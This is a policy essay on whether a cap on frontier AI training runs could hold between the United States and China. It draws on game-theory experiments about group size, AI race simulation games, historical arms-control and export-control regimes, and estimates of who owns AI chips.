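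Market experiments had already found a similar pattern. In *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), participants ran imaginary firms in markets of two to five. The firms all earn more if they all limit production, but each can gain by producing extra, so the situation resembles an unenforced cap. Pairs of firms limited production more than groups of four did. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies that agree, including one from 2018 in which firms that could not communicate limited production more as their number fell from six to four and from four to two.

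### Why each extra player makes cooperation riskier

Martinez-Martinez and Normann explain their result by strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about what the others will do when the group could settle into either cooperating or defecting. As in the stag hunt, each extra player raises the chance that at least one will fail to cooperate.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Pittsburgh in which students played a repeated game in groups of two, four or ten. After each round, the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing. Each player earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if nobody did. Whatever the others did, a player earned $9 more by defecting: $29 instead of $20 if all the others cooperated, and $11 instead of $2 if even one of them defected.

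Suppose a player has to choose between defecting from the start and cooperating until somebody else defects. Cooperating costs $9 in the first round. If all the others cooperate too, it earns the player an extra $9 in every later round, or $27 in total, since there are three later rounds on average. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that all the others cooperate is more than 9/27, or one third. A player with one partner needs to be only 33 percent confident in that partner. A player with three partners, if their choices are independent, needs to be about 69 percent confident in each, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about one third.

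The researchers also ran games in which cooperating cost only $1. At that cost, a player needed 33 percent confidence in each partner in a group of four, and 69 percent in a group of ten. The table shows how people behaved in the last five of their 20 games, once they had some experience.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in later rounds |
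|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Doubling the group from two to four eliminated cooperation when cooperating was expensive. Lowering the cost brought cooperation in groups of four back to roughly the level of the pairs in later rounds, as the calculation predicts. The calculation was less accurate for first rounds, when people were much more willing to try cooperating if it cost only a dollar. More than a third of players in the groups of ten tried cooperating, but in those five games nobody saw all nine others cooperate.

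The same calculation fits the Düsseldorf experiment less well. Players there could react to a defection within a fraction of a second, so they lost almost nothing if a partner defected at the start. To justify cooperating, they needed only 0.2 percent confidence that a single partner would cooperate, 12 percent for each of three partners and 45 percent for each of eight. Anyone who thought each of the others was as likely as not to cooperate should have cooperated in groups of every size, but most people in the larger groups didn't. Strategic uncertainty seems to predict the direction of the group-size effect much better than the level of cooperation.

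Pairs in Düsseldorf, with almost instant detection, cooperated only a little more than pairs in Pittsburgh, who had to wait for the next round. The comparison is rough because the payoffs and participants differed, but it matters for how much weight to put on frequent inspections, which should make it safer to trust a rival.

### Talking, newcomers and free-riders

Boczoń and colleagues then took the setting where people cooperated least, four players with a cost of $9, and let the group exchange messages before each game. First-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to more than 95 percent, and about 80 percent of choices in later rounds were cooperative.

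They also tested the messages in games that had only an even chance of continuing after each round. The expected reward for cooperating was $9, equal to the cost, so cooperation was barely worthwhile even for someone certain that the others would cooperate. Only 30 percent cooperated in the first round, and 4.4 percent did later. The messages seem to have removed people's doubts about one another, but not to have made cooperation attractive when there was so little to gain from it.

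Governments can talk to each other, so the near-zero rate among four strangers who could not talk probably exaggerates how hard it would be for four capable states to keep a cap. The second result suggests that talks would do little unless detection and penalties had already made the cap worth keeping. A government preparing a secret training run would also have good reason to lie about its plans, while the students in the chat had little.

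Some participants switched group size halfway through the session. When they moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18.3 to 60.0 percent. When they moved from pairs to groups of four, they kept cooperating for a while, but the rate had fallen to 16.7 percent by the tenth game. If the United States and China developed a habit of compliance, it might similarly last for a time as other countries became able to train frontier models, and then fade.

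In a further version, everyone in a group of four got the benefits of cooperation if any two members cooperated. These groups succeeded 25.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for pairs in which both members had to cooperate. Each player in the groups of four hoped that two of the others would cooperate instead. The groups of four still did better than groups in which all four had to cooperate, which succeeded in only one round out of 1,145. The experiment is a small-scale version of the free-riding from outside a treaty that Barrett worried about, and it suggests that an agreement needs to name the states that must hold back.

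### Partial restraint

Another 70 people in Düsseldorf played the same games with a slider instead of the two buttons, so they could cooperate at any level between zero and full. Some economists expect this to help cooperation, because a cautious player can begin with a small concession and raise it as others respond.

In the regression that Martinez-Martinez and Normann report, cooperation in pairs was roughly 20 points lower with the slider than without it. Hardly any groups using the slider reached full cooperation, and few people were willing to raise their cooperation first and wait for the others to follow. Larger groups still cooperated less than smaller ones, but the decline was gentler because cooperation started lower.

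The slider experiment may show that a clear line is easier to keep than a sliding scale. If a partner moves from 80 percent to 60, the other player can't easily tell whether to retaliate, and a small retaliation may look like a fresh provocation. Voluntary pledges, in which each government chooses its own ceiling and tightens it as others do, would be vulnerable to this problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has several thresholds, but they are the same for everyone, and an inspector can tell which side of a threshold a training run falls on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against thresholds of that kind.

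Other researchers have found smaller effects. In a 2009 public-goods experiment by Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, groups of four cooperated slightly more in the early rounds when they had two options than when they had ten, but the number of options made no difference for pairs. Kartal and colleagues reported in 2021 that some players of a trust game built up trust in steps, and that this clearly helped in certain conditions.

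### Experiments in which larger groups do better

Experiments with public-goods games seem to contradict all this. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays a fixed amount to each member of the group, including those who gave nothing.

Isaac, Walker and Williams ran such games in 1994 with groups of four, ten, 40 and 100, and did not find that the large groups did worse. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman ran them in 2016 with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, and larger groups contributed significantly more. In *Cooperation in small groups* (2015), Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return on each token was low, and less when it was high. They also tried groups of two and three in the high-return games, and pairs cooperated most.

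Much of the disagreement comes from the payoffs. Suppose a token is worth 1 to its owner if kept and pays 0.3 to every member if put in the fund. Contributing it costs the owner 0.7 in a group of any size, but it creates 1.2 in total for a group of four and 30 for a group of a hundred. The Düsseldorf experiment instead held the gains from cooperation constant across group sizes. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that the thought of a larger total benefit can outweigh the usual disadvantage of large groups when few people would cooperate anyway.

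The group sizes differ too. An experiment whose smallest group has ten people cannot detect a collapse in cooperation between groups of two and groups of four. Most public-goods games also end after a known number of rounds, which leaves little room for the threat that cooperation will stop if someone cheats. They largely test generosity, and one selfish member does limited damage.

These results therefore apply more to the shared costs of a cap, such as inspectors, than to the training limit itself. If a single violation could cause the disaster, the limit is closer to the Pittsburgh game.

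### From students to governments

The Düsseldorf participants earned between €10 and €18 for about an hour. Their behaviour is good evidence that extra players make cooperation harder, even among people who have no quarrel, can see at once when someone defects and face the same incentives in every group. Governments are unlikely to be immune to doubts about a third or fourth party, since they have more to lose and see less of what the others are doing.

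The 57 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance that Washington and Beijing would keep a cap. The experimenters paid people for their own earnings, so they had no reason to want their partner to do badly, which removes the problem of relative gains. A student who was cheated lost a few cents and could respond immediately, whereas a government might not discover a hidden training run for months and might believe that the resulting lead was permanent.

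Other differences make the laboratory results too pessimistic. Most participants could not talk to each other, and all of them played each game with new, anonymous partners. Two governments have embassies and decades of dealings with each other, and can spend years negotiating and testing an inspection system before relying on it.

Experience might matter as well. Waichman and colleagues ran a market game in 2014 with both students and managers. When the players could not communicate, pairs of firms colluded more often than groups of three, but among the managers the difference was not statistically significant.

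### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games lack the controls of a laboratory experiment but can use informed players and a realistic scenario. The best-documented one on this subject is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

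Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Most games had eight to twelve participants. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

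Cooperation was rare and usually came late. The American and Chinese teams often opened negotiations when the race was nearly over, but under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was not. Teams that had put more work into verification made cheating harder. Hurried agreements often ended in cyberattacks or military conflict, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

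Companies tended to ally with their own governments, so four teams often became two blocs. Having only two sides didn't produce a deal, and it may even have sharpened the rivalry, since each bloc feared being at the other's mercy if the other won. The facilitators came to think that neither side would accept the other finishing first unless they had guaranteed each other's political independence.

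Chip supplies came up often in the games. In about a third of the more recent ones, the Chinese team's interest in compute led it to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC's factories. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the game world less stable.

No team delayed launching its most advanced AI over an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This is striking because many players knew the dangers well, and five of the games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk seriously.

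The games are much weaker evidence than the experiments about the effect of group size. Nearly all of them had four teams, so they can't show how results would differ with two or eight. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They report what "usually" or "often" happened and give few counts. The rules allowed secret research and a decisive finish, which makes betrayal tempting. The players were mostly young Europeans and Americans, who had to imagine how China's leaders would behave.

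Even so, the failures consistently happened because the players ran out of time, a cause that the short laboratory games could not include. According to the facilitators, the teams had the best chance of success when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then signed a treaty with strict verification.

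## Earlier treaties among few states and few suppliers

Governments have tried both limits agreed among a few states and controls on supply before. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships. During the Cold War the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and since the 1970s the Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to stop the spread of equipment for making nuclear bombs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did both by limiting a group of chemicals and banning trade in them with countries outside the treaty.

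| Agreement | Parties | Suppliers | Rule | Enforcement | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | The same 5, which were also leading shipbuilders | Ceilings on battleships and aircraft carriers | Each watched the others; no inspectors | 1923 to 1936, when Japan left |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 governments and the European Community at signing; now nearly every state | A limited number of chemical companies | Cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals | Trade ban with outsiders; payments to poor countries | Since 1989 |
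| CoCom | 17 at its largest | Firms in the member states | Shared lists of goods to keep from communist states | National export licences | 1949 to 1994, after the Soviet collapse |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 at first, now 48 | Many firms in many countries | Conditions on nuclear exports | National export licences | Since the mid-1970s |

### Five navies and their battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets they could barely afford. In February 1922, after meeting in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy limiting capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which governments then measured naval power. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of replacement ships each, Japan 315,000, and France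 and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories could start none for ten years. The treaty named the 70 ships the navies could keep and gave them six months to disable the surplus.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required parties to report the size and building dates of each replacement ship, but gave nobody a right to check. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022), a study of why some weapons agreements work and others fail, suggests that the negotiators may have expected each government to watch the others' shipyards. This was reasonable for battleships, because a hull of that size sits in a dock for years. Weight was harder to judge, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers. Foreign observers could count these ships but could not weigh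 them. Inspectors who counted AI chips would similarly find it hard to tell what the chips were computing.

The treaty also placed a small control on suppliers. Members could not build a warship for another country that was bigger than the treaty allowed them to build for themselves, or transfer their own warships to foreign navies.

American industrial capacity was a major reason the others agreed to negotiate. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, recounts that Japan's naval leaders considered 70 percent of the American tonnage essential, but accepted 60 percent because they expected to fall further behind in an open race. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, told colleagues that the ratio would constrain the British and Americans. An unequal ceiling can therefore suit the weaker side, because it stops the stronger one from increasing its lead. An equal cap on AI training might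 appeal to China for the same reason.

Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments already wanted, which probably understates its effect. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume ten years without a major war, and Katō privately admitted that Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned. But according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, and it is hard to imagine Congress scrapping so much while Japan kept building. The competition did move to smaller ships, and the powers had to meet again in 1927 and 1930 to deal with them. Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it had given up.

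The treaty ended because Japan, one of its five parties, withdrew, not because of pressure from a sixth navy. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and their influence grew in the 1930s. Meanwhile, Congress was reluctant to pay even for ships that the treaty allowed, partly because it expected further limits to make them useless. Japan had feared losing a shipbuilding race in 1921, but according to historians whom Costlow quotes, slow American and British building had made a race look tempting by the 1930s. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which Time magazine described as long expected. One party's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so it lapsed two years later.

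The treaty was in force for a little over 13 years. Five members were few enough for it to hold for most of that time, because leaving would probably have set off an American building programme that Japan could not match. Having few members did not help once Japan doubted that the programme would come. A compute cap that relied on the threat of renewed competition could weaken in the same way, since a state that has held back for a decade may no longer look ready to compete.

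### The Montreal Protocol and what each state wanted anyway

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, and later amendments required a phase-out. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2011) reports that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by more than 95 percent.

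The Montreal Protocol at first appears to be good evidence for both claims about small numbers. A limited number of companies made CFCs, with the American firm DuPont producing about a quarter of the world's supply, and parties could not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains why the trade ban worked. Cutting the chemicals could still be a prisoner's dilemma, but once enough countries had joined, each of the others was better off joining too, as with adopting a common telecommunications standard.

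But if industrial countries would have made the cuts alone, as Barrett thought, the small number of producers explains little. Sunstein gives the American government's own estimates from the 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties act under the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

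For the United States, acting alone to cut CFCs would have been worth about 65 times what it cost. The benefits would have come mainly from skin cancers avoided up to 2165, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if they were overestimated fifty times over. The United States had already banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, according to an OECD history.

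The evidence for other industrial countries is weaker. The European Community, led by Britain, France and Italy, wanted to wait for more research, and Britain was protecting its chemical company ICI. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between an American proposal of 95 percent and a European proposal to freeze production. Perhaps the Europeans had the same interests as the Americans and doubted the science, or perhaps they hoped to benefit from American cuts while their own firms kept selling. Sunstein gives no European estimate that would show which explanation is right.

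Economists have disagreed about how much the Montreal Protocol changed. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts matched what each country would have chosen for itself. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares the emissions implied by the Protocol with the path countries were on when each managed its own emissions, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both could be partly right if the United States would have made its cuts without a treaty but the worldwide phase-out required one.

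Poor countries used few CFCs, but production could have moved there. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with $240 million. Barrett concludes that enforcing rich countries' own cuts was comparatively easy, and that the hard part was making them pay for poor countries to take part.

Few of these advantages would carry over to a compute cap. Leading governments don't currently act as if restraint on AI would be in their interest even if their rivals carried on. American industry dropped its opposition to CFC limits in 1986, when safe substitutes were in sight, but a developer who wants the most capable model has no obvious substitute for a large training run. CFCs also spread through the air, where scientists anywhere can measure them, and even so one violation went unnoticed for years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been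 rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in 1949. It had no treaty, but its members kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods such as computers and advanced machine tools, and each government refused its own firms licences to sell them to communist countries. Exceptions required every member's consent. At its largest, the committee had 17 members, made up of the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

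The embargo lasted more than forty years, much longer than the naval treaty, most likely because its members all feared the Soviet Union. They still disagreed over how much trade to give up. Western Europe sold far more to the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so it lost more from each embargoed item. In 1982 the United States used sanctions to try to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, which the agreed lists did not cover. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and President Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

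Companies from two member countries committed the worst known breach. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Both firms got their export licences by describing the goods falsely. The sale did not become a public scandal until 1987. Only a few firms in the world could make such equipment, but this did not prevent the sale, because licensing officials relied on what the exporters told them.

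It is difficult to say how much CoCom slowed Soviet technology, since central planning would have held back the Soviet computer industry anyway. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

CoCom is the closest precedent for controls on chip technology, and two of its members, Japan and the Netherlands, now supply essential chip-making machines. It shows that allied suppliers can cooperate for decades against a common rival, but the Soviet Union never agreed to the embargo. A cap that included China would require a supply system that China also accepted as fair, which is harder to run.

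### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and A. Q. Khan

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology then started meeting to agree on conditions of sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists seven governments as joining in 1974: the United States, the Soviet Union (now listed as Russia), Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. The group had 15 members by 1978, 27 by 1991 and 48 by 2013.

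The group's guidelines cover goods made specially for nuclear use and, since 1992, dual-use goods, which also have industrial uses. Buyers of the specialised goods must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and promise not to make nuclear explosives. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own licences. Members do tell one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, so that the buyer can't simply get the goods from another member.

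In its early years the group was nearly dormant, and it held no regular meetings between 1978 and 1991. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* points out that each of the two sets of guidelines followed an event that exposed a gap in the existing controls.

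The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew partly because the technology spread. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all developed uranium enrichment of their own before they joined in the 1990s. Bringing new suppliers in is better than leaving them out, but the group decides by consensus, so each new member adds a possible veto. Large members can also secure exceptions to its rules. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, from the rule on full inspections.

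The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the limits on nuclear supply. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuges that European governments were developing to enrich uranium, and he took the designs home. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms and built its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television a few months later.

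The parts on that ship came from a factory in Malaysia, and the network did much of its trading through Dubai. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan did not belong to the group. But the network also used engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, which were all members by 2000. Khan split the centrifuge into parts that each looked harmless and ordered them from ordinary engineering firms, so he did not need a supplier of finished machines. In 2004 the group's members agreed to require licences even for unlisted goods if the exporter's government suspected a nuclear-weapons use.

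The Nuclear Suppliers Group almost certainly made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but the Khan network still sold nuclear technology for about fifteen years before governments broke it up.

### Are chips easier to control than nuclear goods?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell advanced AI chips only to states that accept inspections of their AI development. Belfield argues that this is practical because each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 suppliers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one supplier. The firms at those steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

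The difference could be large. Suppose each maker of a good has an independent 95 percent chance of refusing every forbidden sale. A buyer who tries them all will get nothing 95 percent of the time if there is one maker, 74 percent of the time if there are six, and only 5 percent of the time if there are 59. Since a chip-maker needs every step, one closed step is enough to stop production. This calculation understates the advantage in one respect, because it ignores how hard it is to become a maker. A competent machine shop could make many centrifuge parts, while Belfield notes that the leading chip firms have kept near-monopolies for years despite rivals' attempts to get a share of their high profits.

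Making chips is therefore probably easier to control than making centrifuges. But finished chips may not be easier to control than nuclear material, for several reasons unrelated to the number of makers.

Ordinary nuclear power stations mostly run on uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, so a government that wants weapons has to process it further, and inspectors look for that step. An AI chip can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run without any such step. Enrichment also leaves uranium particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces, sometimes long after the work has stopped, whereas a finished training run leaves nothing comparable outside the computers that did it. A huge data centre is easy to see, as Belfield says, but a thousand H100s, which could break the draft treaty's cap in under two weeks, need little more than a megawatt and would fit in an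 ordinary commercial building.

Belfield argues that advanced chips are difficult to stockpile because better ones soon replace them, so a country that loses its supply quickly falls behind. This is a good argument when the concern is staying at the frontier, but it is much weaker when the limit is a fixed cap. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a country can still exceed it with chips bought years earlier.

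The nuclear system also had decades to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members didn't agree on the model for its inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield expects an equivalent body for AI to take years or decades, and thinks it is more likely to be made up of American allies than to include China. His supplier comparison therefore supports a club that denies chips to outsiders more strongly than a cap that binds the two leading rivals.

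### Comparing many agreements

Among these four cases, the agreement with the fewest parties ended after 13 years, and the one with the most is still working. This doesn't show that large groups cooperate better, because the cases differ in almost everything else. The Washington treaty limited weapons that the parties thought they might use against each other, while the Montreal Protocol limited a refrigerant. Four cases are enough to refute a strict rule, such as that five states can always keep a limit or that 190 never can, but not to show how much difference one more party makes. They also leave out the agreements that governments failed to reach.

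Failed talks give mixed evidence on whether having fewer parties makes agreement easier. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the naval powers failed to extend the 1922 limits to smaller ships at Geneva in 1927, though there were no more of them than in 1922. A 1932 conference of 31 countries also failed to limit armies, but its aims were much broader.

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. They conclude that agreements are more feasible when fewer countries have to take part, and they attribute much of the success of Cold War arms control to there being only two great powers. The American and Soviet treaties had complicated rules, which usually make an agreement fragile, but only two governments had to settle them and they applied in peacetime. A compute cap limited to two states would share those features. Scharre and Lamberth base their conclusion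 on their reading of the cases, without a statistical test, and treat the number of countries as one influence among several. They consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all, which is discouraging for limits on AI if governments expect it to decide wars.

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, used a more formal method to examine 22 agreements made since the First World War, looking for combinations of conditions that recur among the failures. In one combination, great powers were rivals and the agreement limited each state's total equipment. In another, great powers were rivals and no outside body carried out the agreement. The Washington treaty had both combinations, and Lippert scored it 0.4 on a scale where 1 is full success.

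A compute cap would put national limits on great-power rivals, which is the first of these combinations. The inspectors in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might help with the second, but they would answer to a Council made up of the rivals. Lippert's evidence covers only conventional weapons in Europe, and he did not test the number of parties, so the study can't show whether two rivals do better than five. It does suggest the kind of relationship between the parties matters a great deal.

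Agreements between two countries have repeatedly broken down because of third countries. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, because it was worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained from 2007 that the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles did not bind China, then tested missiles that violated it, and both sides abandoned it in 2019. Scharre and Lamberth point out that American and Russian cuts to long-range nuclear weapons lasted longer because both countries had so many more warheads than anyone else. They warned in 2022 that China's growing arsenal could end those cuts too.

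## Who can train frontier models and who controls the chips

Third countries could threaten a US-China cap on AI training in the same way if they were close to training their own frontier models.

### The developers

The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all American. Epoch AI estimates their compute from the electrical power they disclose, their financial filings and its own study of large data centres.

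| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These figures cover everything the developers did with their chips, but a single training run needs far fewer chips. About 100,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in two months, so even SpaceXAI could have done six runs of that size at once.

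China has much less compute but enough to train at this scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. At its chips' rated speed, this one site could also repeat the Grok 4 run in about two months. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's chips may not perform as well as that speed suggests.

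Epoch AI also refers to six leading Chinese AI companies, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Adding them to the five American developers gives about eleven firms in two states. This is probably a slight overcount, because some of the six may not have trained a model near the frontier.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total. The database covers only models that Epoch AI considers notable, so it would miss a secret project.

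A company in a third country could rent the chips it needed to catch up instead of buying them. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a newcomer renting on this scale would probably have to rent from an American company, and the American government could tell that company to refuse.

### Who owns the chips

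Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, summarises Epoch AI's count of AI chips and their owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to a named company and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. These figures are in H100-equivalents, although the study calls them chips. The table combines these totals with the hyperscalers' share and with the estimate for Google in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

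| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.3 | 46% |
| Other companies that Epoch AI names, including xAI | about 1.4 | 7% |
| Companies based in mainland China | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% |

The last row is the difficult one for a cap because it combines smaller companies that Epoch AI knows about with owners it cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total, although Epoch AI did not try to find the smaller sites.

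The total has probably doubled since then. The five main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the designers shipped another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the total to about 42 million. Shipments of Google's own chips fit this pace, rising from just under 1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If "everyone else" has kept its 17 percent share, that group now owns about 7 million.

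Epoch AI can also estimate which countries the chips end up in, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and customs offices record the shipments. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on these estimates, puts the American share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China holds about 18 percent of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

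The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries. Much of that may still belong to American firms, since hyperscalers often build abroad. Location and ownership both matter for a cap because the host government controls the building, while the American government can give orders to the company.

### How much compute China has

The figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that these came to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median gives China about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total.

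Other estimates are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from the demand for AI in China and gets about 2.8 million. The analyst describes the method as largely guesswork, but a colleague who independently counted the supply of chips reached nearly the same number. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If those chips do as much computing per watt as OpenAI's fleet, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, although the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

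Even 2.8 million would be only about a seventh of the 2025 world total, so the estimates all put China far behind the United States. They differ on how much of China's compute an inspector would find in official sales records. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, similarly warn readers to treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

Chinese companies can also use chips outside China, because American rules generally allow them to rent computing power in other countries. Epoch AI leaves this rented computing power out of its smuggling estimates. China's own chip holdings could also rise quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same top speed as an H100, so approval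 would add more than half of China's recorded 2025 total.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designed the chips that provided 66 percent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google, which designs chips mainly for its own data centres, had 22 percent, while AMD and Amazon had 5 percent each and China's Huawei had 3 percent. Four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

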